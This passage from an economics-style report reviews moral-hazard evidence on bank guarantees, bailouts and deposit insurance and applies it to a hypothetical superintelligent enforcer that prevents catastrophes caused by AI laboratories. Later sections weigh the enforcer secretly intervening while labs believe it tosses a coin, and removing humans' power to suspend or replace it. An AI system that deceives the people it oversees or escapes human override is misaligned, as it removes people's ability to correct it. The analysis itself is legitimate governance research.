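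*Government Guarantees, Transparency, and Bank Risk-taking* (Cordella, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2016) examines how far this argument goes, using a model in which a bank's effort determines the chance that its loans succeed. Some creditors can see how careful the bank is and adjust the interest they charge, which disciplines it. The others set their rates by how careful they expect it to be. A guarantee makes borrowing cheaper but also removes the discipline, so its effect depends on how many creditors can see the bank's behaviour. With the paper's illustrative numbers, a guarantee makes the bank less careful if more than 38.5 per cent of uninsured creditors can see how careful it is, and more careful if fewer can.

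That result assumes that the bank's capital, the part of its funding that comes from its owners, is fixed. When banks choose how much capital to hold, they hold some to reassure creditors, who know that owners with more to lose will be more careful. Creditors with a guarantee don't need this reassurance, so the bank replaces capital with debt, which is cheaper, and its owners have less to lose. The table shows the chance that the loans succeed, calculated from the paper's equations and illustrative numbers.

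| | No guarantee | Full guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Capital fixed at 15%, all creditors watching | 70% | 61.5% |
| Capital fixed at 15%, no creditors watching | 54% | 61.5% |
| Bank chooses its capital, no creditors watching | 67% | 60% |

A guarantee to creditors who do not monitor the bank improves the bank's behaviour if its capital is fixed, but worsens it if the bank can choose how much capital to hold. In this calculation, the guarantee leads a bank with that choice to cut its capital from 79 per cent to zero. No real bank holds close to 79 per cent, so the size of the effect means little, but Cordella and colleagues find an effect in the same direction across a broad range of numbers. They could not derive the overall effect on risk algebraically, so they rely on simulations.

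A legal minimum for capital blocks this response, but only for banks that would have held no more than the minimum anyway. The bank in Repullo's model is in that position, which is one reason a lender of last resort does not change the bank's choice of loans. Cordella and colleagues also find that a bank that can choose how much to disclose discloses less under a guarantee.

None of this refutes the argument for rescue after outside shocks, because the 2016 model has none. Its guarantee covers failures that the bank could have made less likely. Cordella and colleagues find that the part of such a guarantee that protects the owners always makes the bank less careful.

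### What carries over to an enforcer

Suppose the laboratory from the last section also has a future worth 10, which a catastrophe would end. Whatever the laboratory does, there is a 60 per cent chance that its rivals will cause a catastrophe this year. On average, then, it has only 4 to lose through its own fault. With the same gains from risk as before, it chooses x = 0.4, a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

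If an enforcer stops 90 per cent of crises and permanently closes any laboratory that causes one, the chance that the rivals end the laboratory's future falls to 6 per cent, even if they carry on as before. The laboratory now has 9.4 to lose, so it reduces x to 0.13, and its chance of causing a catastrophe falls to 1.3 per cent. If the enforcer instead handed the laboratory back intact after every crisis, the laboratory would lose its future only when the enforcer failed. It would choose x = 0.55, and its chance of causing a catastrophe would be 5.5 per cent.

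Protection from disasters that others cause can therefore make a laboratory more careful, as long as it could still lose its future by causing one itself. The enforcer would have to tell the two apart when a crisis could have begun with a stolen model, a supplier's mistake or the laboratory's own neglect. Closing careful laboratories by mistake would make every laboratory's future worth less, and sparing careless ones would give them less to fear.

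The value effect would also do little to restrain actors who don't place much value on survival. A start-up about to run out of money has little future to protect, and the same is true of a manager who expects to leave before anything goes wrong. A developer that believes the first company to build superintelligence will win everything may care more about that prize than about any business it could lose.

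Even a laboratory that guards its future might neglect its own emergency shutdown system if it expects the enforcer to do the job, as Repullo's bank neglects its cash. A penalty for needing the enforcer would give the laboratory a reason to maintain the system. But a flat penalty would also leave a careful, unlucky laboratory with less to protect, which is Castiglionesi and Wagner's objection to Bagehot. Penalizing careless laboratories more heavily than unlucky ones would largely avoid this problem.

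## Can a guarantor credibly refuse to rescue the reckless?

For a promise to rescue banks only in bad years to work, the central bank must let reckless banks fail in normal years. But when a bank is collapsing, a rescue may cost much less than letting it fail, so the bank's owners may expect the central bank to give in.

### The Samaritan's dilemma

The economist James Buchanan named this problem in his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*. A Samaritan gives money to a man in need, hoping he will go back to work, but he takes it and does not work. If she stopped giving, he would work, but she would have to watch him go hungry first. According to an account of the essay in ProMarket, an economics website, Buchanan thought people had become too "soft" to stop giving. They weigh costs and benefits over the short term, and lack the "strategic courage" to accept pain now for a better result later.

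A guarantor can fall into the same trap without feeling any pity:

1. Before a crisis, the guarantor wants everyone to believe that it will refuse to rescue the reckless, because this belief would make them careful.
2. Somebody takes the risk anyway, and a crisis begins. A refusal cannot undo the carelessness, and would now do more damage than a rescue.
3. The guarantor therefore carries out the rescue.
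4. Everyone can foresee this from the start, so the threat makes nobody careful.

Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce beforehand is no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes. Schmidtchen, in *To Help or not to Help*, treats the Samaritan's dilemma as an example of it. A rescuer has to act last. This is a disadvantage in the dilemma as Dijkstra (2006) describes it in *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid*, where the Samaritan can get her best outcome only if the others act after her.

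Some economists doubt that Buchanan's example is a dilemma. *Sado-Masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* finds that if the Samaritan is altruistic enough, both sides are content, and neither could do better without making the other worse off. *Altruism and Strategic Courage* adds that the dilemma arises only if she also dislikes helping someone who makes no effort. But both papers consider only the Samaritan and the man she helps. When a laboratory relies on an enforcer, the rest of the world bears most of the risk that the enforcer will fail, and has no reason to be content with that.

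The Hungarian economist János Kornai described a similar problem in socialist economies, where state-owned firms that made losses never had to close. He called it the soft budget constraint. Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021) quotes the economist Gérard Roland as saying that these firms therefore hardly responded to prices and kept demanding more supplies, which led to general shortages. The guarantee changed the everyday behavior even of managers who never took a large gamble.

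Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2003), in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*, compare the difficulty of refusing a rescue with other problems of commitment. Suppose a ministry pays 100 for a factory that will be worth 120. A careless manager runs out of money before the factory is finished, and completing it will cost another 50. The ministry pays, because for 50 more it gets a factory worth 120. It ends up spending 150 on that factory, which it would never have agreed to at the start. A manager who expects the extra 50 has little reason to keep to the budget.

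### Failing together

A regulator may be willing to let one bank fail but not the whole banking system. Banks can exploit this by all taking the same risk, which economists call collective moral hazard.

*Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) models two banks that each choose one of two industries to lend to. They succeed or fail together if they choose the same industry, and independently if they don't. When only one bank fails, the other buys it at a discount. When both fail, no bank is left to buy them, so the regulator must either rescue them or sell them to outsiders who would run them less well.

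Suppose each bank's loans fail one time in five, whichever industry it lends to. A bank that stays in business has future profits worth 10, and buying a failed rival adds 4. The table shows what happens if bank B lends to property companies.

| Bank A lends to | Chance that both fail | Chance that only one fails | Value of each bank's future if the regulator rescues both after a joint failure | Value of each bank's future if it never rescues |
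|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property companies too | 20% | 0% | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| Shipping companies | 4% | 32% | 9.0 | 8.6 |

If the banks expect a rescue, each gains by copying the other. Copying makes a joint failure five times as likely, although neither bank is more likely to fail. If they expect no rescue, copying makes them worse off, because they give up the chance to buy a failed rival at a bargain price. In general, the banks copy each other if a rescue after a joint failure is worth more to the owners than the bargain purchase.

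The regulator would like to promise never to rescue the banks. Suppose each failed bank costs the public 2 if the other bank buys it, 5 if the regulator rescues it, and 6 if outsiders buy it. If the banks copy each other and the regulator rescues them, the public's expected loss is 2.0. If the banks believed that the regulator would refuse, they would choose different industries, and the expected loss would be only 1.1. But once both banks have failed, the regulator breaks its promise because rescuing each bank costs the public 1 less than letting outsiders buy it.

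The regulator could rescue the banks but take most of the owners' shares. In this example, it would have to take more than 60 per cent to make copying unprofitable. Acharya and Yorulmazer point out that owners left with too small a stake may run the bank badly. If the owners need to keep at least half, the regulator can take at most 50 per cent, and the banks still copy each other.

Small banks have more reason than large ones to take the same risks as other banks. A large bank can buy a small one that fails, so it prefers to take different risks. A small bank cannot afford to buy a large one, and it is more likely to be worth rescuing if the large one has failed too. However, small banks may follow large ones for other reasons, so herding alone does not prove that a guarantee caused it. Jackson and Pernoud (2025) show in *Optimal Regulation and Investment Incentives in Financial Networks*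 that banks also want to match the risks of those that owe them money, because solvency is worth most when their debtors can pay.

Banks can also copy how much risk others take. In Farhi and Tirole (2012), *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, each bank decides how much cash to keep for a crisis. The central bank can help banks through it by cutting interest rates, but lower rates also encourage worthless projects throughout the economy. This waste is roughly the same however many banks need help, so the central bank will accept it to save many banks but not a few.

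In one numerical example that fits the model, a bank with 10 of its own money invests 16.7 and keeps 8.3 in cash if it expects no help. If it expects help, it invests 20 and keeps no cash. Either expectation can prove correct. If all the banks keep cash, none needs help and the central bank leaves interest rates alone. If none keeps cash, the central bank has to act. As Farhi and Tirole put it, "It is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles." The banks do better when none of them keeps cash, but society does worse.

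Breaking up large banks would not help in this model, because the central bank faces the same choice whether ten large banks or a hundred small ones have no cash. Each rescue also makes the next crisis more likely, since it shows banks that the central bank is willing to help.

### Ambiguity, delay and rules

Central banks sometimes refuse to say whether they would rescue a bank, a policy known as constructive ambiguity. In the two-bank example, copying is no longer profitable if the owners think the chance of a rescue is below 40 per cent. But the regulator would then have to refuse more often than not, even though a rescue is cheaper every time. It would willingly leave the decision to chance only if rescue and refusal cost the same. In Xavier Freixas's 1999 model of constructive ambiguity, as Acharya and Yorulmazer describe it, larger banks cost more to close, so the regulator always rescues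 a bank that is large enough.

A regulator may also hold back because it does not know how serious the trouble is. Nosal and Ordoñez (2013), in *Uncertainty as Commitment*, consider a government that sees one bank in trouble but cannot tell whether others will follow. If the trouble is isolated, a healthy bank can take over the failing one, and a rescue would waste public money.

Suppose each of two banks has a project that will be worth 4 if someone pays 1 to keep it going. If the government provides that money, it costs society 3, because taxes also do damage. The government also cannot keep a healthy bank from taking the help, which wastes another 2 if only one bank is in trouble. Compared with an immediate rescue, waiting saves 4 if only one bank is in trouble and loses 1 if both are. The government should therefore wait unless it is more than 80 per cent sure that both are in trouble.

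If the government waits, the first bank to run out of cash fails, and the second may get help. Neither wants to be first, so each tries to keep slightly more cash than the other. In the simple version of the model, this continues until both have enough cash to survive without help, and the government doesn't have to promise anything to bring this about.

The effect is weaker if luck also helps decide which bank runs out of money first, or if one bank is too large for any other to take over. A bank that large expects a rescue and takes too much risk, and smaller banks can protect themselves by taking slightly less risk than it does. Better information can also weaken the effect, since a government that knows the trouble is widespread has no reason to wait.

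Another approach is to make rules before anyone needs help. Buchanan favoured constitutional rules. *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma* (Dughera and Marciano, 2025) lists among his remedies institutions that keep people from becoming personally involved in welfare programmes. *Aid, ethics, and the Samaritan's dilemma* argues that private rules of this kind can reduce the problem, citing an association that governed poor relief in Chicago from the 1850s to the 1880s.

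Rules can also apply to those who might need rescuing. Farhi and Tirole propose requiring banks to keep enough cash to get through a crisis. The central bank then has no reason to rescue them, so it does not need to threaten a refusal that nobody would believe. If such regulation is expensive, they would apply it first to the banks the authorities would be most tempted to rescue. Banks may try to evade the rule, for example by filling their reserves with cheap assets that lose their value in a crisis. Evasion can spread as other risks do, because a central bank is more likely to step in when many banks' reserves prove worthless.

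*Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation* (Chari and Kehoe, 2013) also starts from a government that cannot keep its promises. In its model, the threat of a costly bankruptcy gives managers a reason to do their jobs well, so a government that could keep its promises would not interfere. Zaretski (2025), in *Optimal macroprudential policy with preemptive bailouts*, summarizes a later version of the paper as showing that a government that cannot keep them may do better to limit firms' debt and tax their size.

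Zaretski's own model is more favourable to rescues. In it, bankers can run off with part of their banks' assets, so depositors lend only as much as the banks' future profits make safe. Promising transfers to all surviving banks raises those profits and makes crises rarer, which resembles the value effect. Zaretski finds that these transfers create no moral hazard, because they don't depend on what any one bank does. But the model assumes that the banks all behave alike in a way that rules out collective moral hazard.

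A backstop enforcer could not easily apply rules like Farhi and Tirole's, because it does not police ordinary carelessness. Human regulators would have to apply them, and those regulators might themselves be counting on the enforcer.

### When refusal would mean extinction

A regulator can let one bank fail as a lesson to the others, but an enforcer that exists to prevent extinction cannot use failure this way, because nobody would survive to learn from it. The laboratories would know this, so they would not believe a threat to stand aside.

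Even a credible threat to refuse rescue might do harm. In the earlier example of one laboratory, an enforcer that stops 90 per cent of crises keeps the danger at 5.6 per cent, and a credible refusal to help would raise it back to 20 per cent. The threat would reduce the danger only if the enforcer were weak. Refusing to rescue banks can make sense because society can survive the few that fail despite the threat.

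Ambiguity has the same drawback if it is genuine. Suppose this enforcer tosses a coin to decide whether to intervene. It then stops only 45 per cent of crises, and the danger is 21 per cent. If it secretly intervenes every time while the laboratory believes it is tossing the coin, the danger falls to 3.8 per cent. But the enforcer could not keep this secret for long, because a fair coin would have only a 1 in 32 chance of producing five interventions in five crises.

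The enforcer also could not let the first catastrophe happen while it waited to see whether a second would follow. It might wait during smaller emergencies, when it was unsure how far the damage would spread. But a superintelligent enforcer would probably work this out sooner than a human government, so the laboratories would have less reason to fear a delay.

But the enforcer can stop a catastrophe and still close the laboratory that caused it, or dismiss its directors. These penalties would deter recklessness only if people believed the enforcer would impose them, and a threat to penalize a few people is much easier to believe than a threat to let everyone die.

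Even this threat has a commitment problem, because punishment cannot undo a crisis that has already happened. Buchanan saw the same problem in enforcing property rights. ProMarket explains that if punishing a violation would hurt an owner more than putting up with it, the violator has no reason to fear punishment.

Laboratories could avoid punishment by failing together. If one of five laboratories causes a crisis, the enforcer can close it and leave its useful work to the other four. If all five have used the same dangerous method, closing them all might cut off medicines or services that millions of people need, so the enforcer might only warn them. Copying the others would then make each laboratory safer from punishment, just as banks in Acharya and Yorulmazer's model are more likely to be rescued if they copy each other.

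Dismissing directors might do less harm than closing laboratories. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite the economist Charles Goodhart's argument that the threat of dismissal matters more to managers than the threat of closure, but add that a bank may be unable to replace its managers' expertise. An enforcer far more capable than humans might avoid this problem, because it could run the laboratory itself until it found new directors.

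### Would a machine's fixed goals help?

Schmidtchen examines three solutions to the Samaritan's dilemma: punishing the recipient over repeated encounters, changing the structure of the game, and delegating the decision to an agent. Only delegation works. A machine with a fixed goal of imposing certain penalties might be such an agent. It would carry out the penalty even if forgiveness seemed better after a crisis, whereas a human regulator can reconsider each time. The point about machines is an inference from a general theory of delegation, which does not deal with them.

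Goertzel's AI Nanny would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals. But fixed goals would not make its threats credible if the goal were to do what is best for people. A machine with that goal would face the Samaritan's dilemma in every crisis, and might forgive every time. It would have to value keeping to the rule even when an exception would do more good.

People would also have to know that the enforcer had this goal. They might learn this from a long record of penalties, but a new enforcer would not have one, so at first they would have to rely on whatever its makers could prove about its design.

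Delegation also fails if people can take the decision back. In the arrangement Rost describes, humans can suspend or replace the system. After a crisis, the responsible laboratory's staff, investors and customers would have good reason to ask for this, and a government that depended on the laboratory might agree. Removing that power would make the penalties more credible, but then nobody could step in if the system punished the wrong laboratory.

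## Do banks, investors and governments take more risk when they expect a rescue?

Governments often guarantee banks because the banks are already in trouble, which makes the effects of a guarantee hard to measure. If the guaranteed banks later fail more often, the guarantee may have made them reckless, or they may have failed because they were already weak. The most useful studies look at guarantees that covered some banks but not their neighbours, or that ended for reasons unrelated to the banks' behaviour.

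### Deposit insurance in the American states

Between 1907 and 1917, eight US states, mostly farming states in the middle of the country, passed laws to insure bank deposits. If a bank failed, a fund would repay its depositors. The banks paid for the fund through small yearly levies, and the states did not guarantee it. Only state-chartered banks could join, so national banks, which held federal charters, operated in the same places without insurance.

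In *Stealing Deposits* (working paper 2016, journal article 2019), Calomiris and Jaremski used the balance sheets of nearly 11,000 banks from 1900 to 1920 to measure how far insured banks diverged from national banks in the same state once insurance began. They then subtracted any similar divergence between state and national banks in nearby states without insurance.

| Estimated effect of insurance on an insured bank | 1900–1920 | Before the First World War |
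|---|---|---|
| Deposits | +30.8% | +20.4% |
| Loans | +24.9% | +15.7% |
| Cash as a share of assets | −3.5 points | −0.4 points |
| Capital as a share of assets | −2.6 points | −2.2 points |

Cash lets a bank repay customers who withdraw their money, and capital absorbs losses on loans, so the insured banks became less safe in both respects. For scale, the Kansas banks that joined the state's scheme had capital worth about 22 per cent of their assets in 1908.

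The timing suggests that insurance caused the change. Nebraska and South Dakota both passed insurance laws in 1909, but neither law took effect. Each state had to pass a new one, and Nebraska's fund started in 1911 and South Dakota's in 1916. Deposits at state banks jumped when the funds started, not when the first laws passed.

Much of the effect came from the wartime boom in farming. Crop prices almost doubled between 1914 and 1919, and insured banks expanded most in counties whose crops rose most in price. Those counties account for most of the growth in deposits and all of the average fall in cash and capital. Calomiris and Jaremski conclude that deposit insurance can look cheap where banks have few tempting risks to take, but prove expensive when one appears.

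Depositors at insured banks also stopped paying attention to risk. Uninsured state banks tended to lose deposits if they had lent out too much of their money or had too little capital. These warning signs made almost no difference to deposits at insured banks, especially during the war, when the banks were taking the largest risks.

These estimates need some caution because they measure the gap between insured banks and national banks, and the national banks changed too. In states with insurance, national banks lost about 14 per cent of their deposits, and raised their cash by 4.2 points and their capital by 2.1 points. Calomiris and Jaremski suggest that lending was becoming riskier, and that uninsured banks had to become safer to keep their customers. If so, part of the effect is that insured banks did not take precautions they would otherwise have needed.

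Crop prices collapsed after 1920. All the state funds stopped operating during the following decade, and depositors lost money in every state but Texas. The funds had always been too small to cover the losses from a crash across a whole farming region. Depositors had made the same mistake as the overconfident laboratory in the earlier example.

Other studies of the same states found less evidence that insurance did harm. Chung and Richardson (2006), in *Deposit Insurance and the Composition of Bank Suspensions in Developing Economies*, used Federal Reserve files that recorded why each bank closed between 1921 and 1929. On average, 6.4 per cent of state banks closed each year in states with insurance, compared with 3.8 per cent elsewhere. But national banks also closed more often in the insured states, which suggests that business conditions there were worse. After allowing for this, Chung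 and Richardson found no clear difference in closure rates in ordinary years. Insured states had fewer closures caused by runs, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money, but a similar number of additional closures caused by mismanagement.

The exception was the year before each state gave up its insurance scheme, when closures surged. Chung and Richardson treat these crises separately from the normal effect of insurance. That is reasonable if the crises had outside causes, but not if years of risky lending led to them.

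Felipe Aldunate's *Deposit insurance, bank risk-taking, and failures* (2019) also finds that insured banks gained deposits, but it finds no overall effect on risk-taking or failures. Calomiris and Jaremski object that an earlier version of the paper compared only the year before insurance began with the year after, in three pairs of states. Their own results suggest that the effect grew over time.

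So the disagreement is partly about whether to count the boom and the crash. They should count when we judge a backstop enforcer, because its job is to prevent catastrophe. It would fail at that job if it encouraged everyone to take the same large gamble when one came along, even if it made ordinary years no more dangerous.

### Unlimited cover in Denmark

In October 2008, soon after the American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the Danish government guaranteed all bank deposits without limit. Until then it had covered only 300,000 kroner (about €40,000) per customer at each bank. Two years later it set a new limit of 750,000 kroner to comply with a European Union rule.

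*Distortive Effects of Deposit Insurance* (Cucic, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) tracks the deposits of 6.5 million people at 92 banks, along with the banks' loans to about 100,000 firms. It classes a bank as weak if the bank had lent a lot relative to its deposits before the crisis. Weak banks relied more on borrowing from financial markets, which froze in 2008. They had also lent more to property companies and unproductive firms, and later lost more on their loans.

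The average bank had lent 120 kroner for every 100 it held in deposits. Relative to that bank, one that had lent 163 kroner for every 100 lost about 1 per cent of its deposits in the third quarter of 2008 and gained about 2 per cent in the fourth, when deposit cover became unlimited.

The behaviour of people with accounts at two or more banks shows why. During 2008 they withdrew more from the weaker bank than from the stronger, particularly if they had deposits above the insured limit of 300,000 kroner. In 2009, when all deposits were covered, customers above the old limit tended to move money to the weaker banks.

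The weak banks used the money to keep lending to weak firms, but according to the 2024 draft, they were no more inclined to lend to such firms under unlimited cover than before it. On this account, the guarantee supported risky lending by directing money to banks that already did a lot of it, not by making any bank more reckless.

In a later presentation of the work, Cucic, Iyer and colleagues reach a harsher conclusion. They compare different banks' lending to the same firm. In 2008, weak banks made deeper cuts than other banks in lending to firms that later defaulted. In 2009, under unlimited cover, weak banks favoured those firms and did not charge them higher interest. This result depends on only 147 defaulting firms out of about 2,500. In the draft, they instead measured risk by a firm's productivity and whether it was in property. The evidence on where deposits went is therefore much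 firmer than the evidence on whether banks changed their attitude to risk.

Neither version can show how banks behave after years of expecting a guarantee, which is the situation laboratories would be in under a permanent enforcer. The Danish banks made their pre-crisis loans before anyone promised unlimited cover, and the promise lasted only two years.

Depositors also acted on a guarantee the government had never announced. Iyer, Jensen and colleagues (2018), in *The Distortive Effects of Too-Big-To-Fail*, found that the banks most important to the financial system kept and attracted deposits above the insured limit during the crisis, even though they cut interest rates more than other banks did. The smaller banks lost funding and reduced their lending. Depositors seem to have concluded that the government would find it hard to let a very large bank fail.

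### Ending a guarantee in Germany

If a guarantee encourages risk, removing it should make banks more careful. In 2001, a lawsuit led to the removal of government guarantees for Germany's publicly owned savings banks. Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2010), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, matched these banks to their borrowers to see what changed. In a column on the economics website VoxEU, they note that theory could not predict the result, because a guarantee can produce both moral hazard and the value effect. Their data cover 1996 to 2006, about five years on each side of the change.

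After the guarantee ended, the savings banks stopped lending to their riskiest borrowers. The average borrower's Z-score, which is higher for firms further from bankruptcy, rose by 7.5 per cent. According to the working paper's abstract, the average loan also shrank by 17.2 per cent, and the remaining borrowers paid 0.46 percentage points more in interest. The published version of *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-taking* adds a comparison with German banks that never had the guarantee. Those banks showed none of these effects.

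*Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline* reports the opposite result for the same banks. Ending the guarantees raised savings banks' borrowing costs. The increase spread from the Landesbanken, large regional public banks in the same network that had also lost their guarantees, and did not come from closer scrutiny by creditors. The Landesbanken's credit ratings fell and their funding became more expensive, according to an abstract from ZEW, a German research institute. Higher costs reduced the value of keeping the savings banks in business, so they took more risk, which is the value effect in reverse.

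The two results may describe different kinds of risk, since a bank can choose safer borrowers and become riskier in other ways. But because the results disagree, the German reform is not clear evidence of moral hazard. The disagreement also suggests that removing a guarantee has different effects from never offering one, because those who relied on it become poorer when they lose it.

In *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (2012), Lammertjan Dam and Michael Koetter studied expected rescues in Germany. They used regional politics to isolate the effect of these expectations, because politics helped to explain which troubled banks received new capital between 1995 and 2006 but, they argue, did not affect the banks' risk directly. Banks with a higher chance of rescue for political reasons took more risk. An increase of two standard deviations in expected support raised the chance that a bank would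 get into serious trouble from 6.6 to 9.4 per cent.

That is an increase of more than 40 per cent. If laboratories responded as strongly to an enforcer, the enforcer would still reduce the danger as long as it stopped more than about 30 per cent of crises. The comparison is rough, because the German figure measures a change in how likely banks thought a rescue was, rather than a move from no guarantee to a reliable one. It also assumes that politics affected risk only through the hope of rescue. A politically favoured bank might have taken more risk anyway, for instance by lending to local projects that its patrons liked.

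### Who borrows in an emergency

Bagehot wanted central banks to lend freely in a panic. The best evidence in his favour comes from the Great Depression, when the regional banks of the US Federal Reserve system followed different policies. The boundary between the Atlanta and St. Louis districts ran through Mississippi, so similar banks in the same state depended on different lenders. The Atlanta Fed lent generously to banks in trouble, while the St. Louis Fed was much more reluctant.

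*Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026), a review of the evidence on why banks fail, describes a 2009 comparison of the two districts by the economists Gary Richardson and William Troost. They found that far fewer banks closed in Atlanta's district, especially in the panic of 1930, and that lending held up better and business recovered sooner there. The comparison shows what emergency loans did once a panic had started, but not whether Atlanta's banks had been less careful beforehand because they expected help.

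*Who Borrows from the Lender of Last Resort?* (2016), by Itamar Drechsler and colleagues, examines the European Central Bank's loans to banks during the euro-area debt crisis and the assets that banks pledged for them. Banks with little capital borrowed more than strong ones and pledged riskier assets. They also used the loans to buy risky assets, including the bonds of governments in financial trouble, so those bonds moved from strong banks to weak ones.

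Repullo's model assumed that a bank could not switch to riskier assets in this way. The loans also departed from Bagehot's rule of lending only against good security. Drechsler and colleagues found signs that some governments encouraged the banks to buy the bonds, so the banks may not have acted purely on their own initiative.

Flanagan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Government Guarantees Affect Deposit Supply?*, found that American banks seek more insured deposits when they become riskier. The premiums they pay for deposit insurance do not rise enough to match the extra risk, so the insurance is worth most to the riskiest banks.

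The average response to an enforcer's guarantee could therefore be misleading. If most laboratories behaved as before but a few desperate ones relied heavily on the enforcer, those few would cause most of the extra crises. They might also grow at the expense of the others, as insured banks did in the Plains states, if investors no longer had a reason to prefer careful laboratories.

### How much did bank guarantees prevent?

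Moral hazard matters less if a guarantee prevents many failures. Correia and colleagues conclude that runs rarely destroyed healthy banks even before the US introduced national deposit insurance in the 1930s, though preventing such failures is the traditional case for that insurance. Banks that failed were nearly always weak already, whether or not they suffered a run. Healthy banks had runs too, but usually survived by borrowing from other banks, raising money from their owners or temporarily suspending withdrawals.

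To estimate how many failed banks could have paid their debts, Correia and colleagues looked at how much of each bank's debts its assets eventually covered. The average was 75 per cent in failures of national banks between 1865 and 1934, and 72 per cent in those that followed a run. If closing a bank did not itself destroy any value, only 8 per cent of failures involved a run on a bank that could have paid its debts. The share rises to 22 per cent if closure destroyed a fifth of a bank's value.

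So a guarantee that prevented all these failures and changed nothing else would have reduced total failures by 8 to 22 per cent. Other failures would need to rise by only about 9 to 28 per cent to cancel the benefit. A rise of that size is well within the range of Dam and Koetter's estimate, and it fits Chung and Richardson's finding that fewer runs and more mismanagement roughly offset each other.

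This calculation leaves out some of the benefit of preventing runs. Runs can hurt an economy without closing a bank, for example when people cannot withdraw their money, and they may have caused more failures in the Great Depression than at other times. But the calculation also leaves out a drawback of preventing runs, which is that they often closed banks that were already insolvent. Before national deposit insurance, failing banks lost an average of 14 per cent of their deposits just before they failed. Since then, they have lost about 2 per cent, and a supervisor has usually decided when to close them. A supervisor may act in a more orderly way than depositors, but can also wait too long.

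*Optimal Deposit Insurance In A Macroeconomic Model With Runs* (2025) combines these effects in a model. As deposit insurance coverage increases, the risk of bank failure first falls, because there are fewer runs, and then rises, because banks manage their risks less carefully. In the model, the best level of coverage for the US in 2008 is close to the actual level. In the laboratory example, the danger instead rose under a weak enforcer and fell under a strong one. The results differ because a stronger enforcer stops more crises of every kind, whereas deposit insurance stops runs but does nothing about bad loans.

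The same limit applies to emergency lending. Correia and colleagues cite evidence from many countries that a banking crisis causes severe falls in lending and output even when the authorities prevent a panic. Generous emergency loans have typically raised banks' share prices only modestly and briefly, because a loan does not replace the money a bank has lost.

### The central bank put

The belief in a central bank put combines three claims that each need separate evidence: that the central bank supports markets when they fall, that investors expect this support and prices therefore reflect it, and that investors take more risk as a result.

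There is good evidence that the US Federal Reserve cuts interest rates in response to falling share prices. Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen found that these falls predict cuts, but bad economic news could cause both, so they also read the records of the Federal Reserve's policy meetings. Officials talked about falling shares before cutting rates, and worried mainly that people who had lost money would spend less. That is a sound reason for a cut, but investors get the support whatever the reason. The evidence covers only a few chairs of the Federal Reserve, and a new one could behave differently.

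*Whatever It Takes?* by Valentin Haddad, Alan Moreira and Tyler Muir provides the strongest evidence for the second claim. It studies asset-purchase announcements by central banks around the world. An announcement can raise prices because investors expect the central bank to buy assets whatever happens, or because they expect it to buy much more if conditions worsen. Option prices depend on how likely investors think large gains and losses are, so changes in those prices help separate the two explanations.

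When the Federal Reserve said in March 2020 that it would buy corporate bonds, markets expected it to support prices about five times as much if conditions worsened as it would in a middling scenario. Much of the effect of such announcements came from this implicit promise of extra support in bad times. The promises continued to affect prices, and how investors reacted to later announcements, after the emergency passed. Investors had inferred a guarantee from an action, as London's bankers did in 1866.

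Neither study measures whether investors went on to take more risk. High prices are not enough to show that they did. Every share must have an owner, so investors as a group cannot respond to a put simply by buying more shares. They could take more risk by borrowing more to buy shares, spending less on protection against a fall, or lending to weaker companies that then expand. A convincing test would have to find such changes among investors who believed in the put, and show that they were not just responding to lower interest rates, which encourage borrowing with or without a guarantee.

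The third claim is therefore plausible but much less well established than the other two. A small investor also differs from a laboratory, which might cause a catastrophe by itself. Nobody can cause a stock-market crash by buying a few shares, so one investor's carelessness hardly changes the chance that the central bank will have to act. The danger comes from many investors doing the same thing, as in collective moral hazard.

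### Towns and countries

For many years, Swedish municipalities could apply to the central government for extra grants when they were short of money, which gave them an incentive to run short. In *Dynamic Commitment and the Soft Budget Constraint* (2010), Per Pettersson-Lidbom used the government's record of more than a thousand such grants to estimate how the expectation of help affected borrowing. On average, a municipality that could count on a rescue had over 20 per cent more debt than if it had been sure of receiving none.

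The study is valuable because it covers governments that answer to voters, and because rescues were so common that municipalities had good reason to expect one. But debt is only a rough measure of risk, because a town that borrows to build a school may be taking advantage of national taxpayers without making a disaster much more likely.

Rescues of whole countries are too few for this kind of study, so researchers have studied the price of government debt instead. In August 1998 Russia stopped paying some of its debts, and the International Monetary Fund and the large economies behind it did not prevent this. Many investors had thought Russia was too important to abandon. Giovanni Dell'Ariccia, Isabel Schnabel and Jeromin Zettelmeyer treated the default as news that future rescues were less likely in their paper *How Do Official Bailouts Affect the Risk of Investing in Emerging Markets?*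 (2006).

If investors had been relying on rescues, then after the Russian default developing countries in general should have had to pay more to borrow, their interest rates should have depended more on the state of their economies, and the gap in rates between strong and weak countries should have widened. The evidence fitted all three predictions. The last two results are the strongest evidence, because general fear among investors after the default could easily have raised interest rates for everyone. But fear might also have made investors more selective, and it is hard to be sure from one event.

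The Russian case shows that lenders had been less selective when they expected a rescue, but not that borrowing governments ran their economies worse. It also shows that a guarantor can change expectations by refusing a rescue once, though the refusal does serious harm to the country concerned.

### Who escaped the loss

In all these cases, the expected rescue would have spared depositors, a bank's owners, bondholders, stock investors or the residents of an indebted town a financial loss. An enforcer that stopped a catastrophe and returned the laboratory intact to its owners would do much the same. The banking studies give some reason to expect more risk-taking under such an enforcer, though their findings differ on how much.

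This evidence is less informative about an enforcer that stops the catastrophe and closes the laboratory, but the American state deposit insurance schemes suggest that closure might not be enough to deter risk-taking. The schemes repaid depositors but did not rescue owners, who lost their shares when a bank failed and could also owe money to its creditors, although insurance reduced that risk. Insured banks nevertheless held less cash and capital. Their owners no longer had to convince depositors that the bank was safe.

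A laboratory also depends on investors, insurers, business customers and talented staff, who may avoid it if it seems likely to cause a disaster, partly because they would suffer too. If the enforcer removed that worry, they might stop asking how the laboratory was run. Penalties for the laboratory would then have to make up for the lost pressure from these outsiders, unless the penalties also hurt the outsiders enough to keep them asking.

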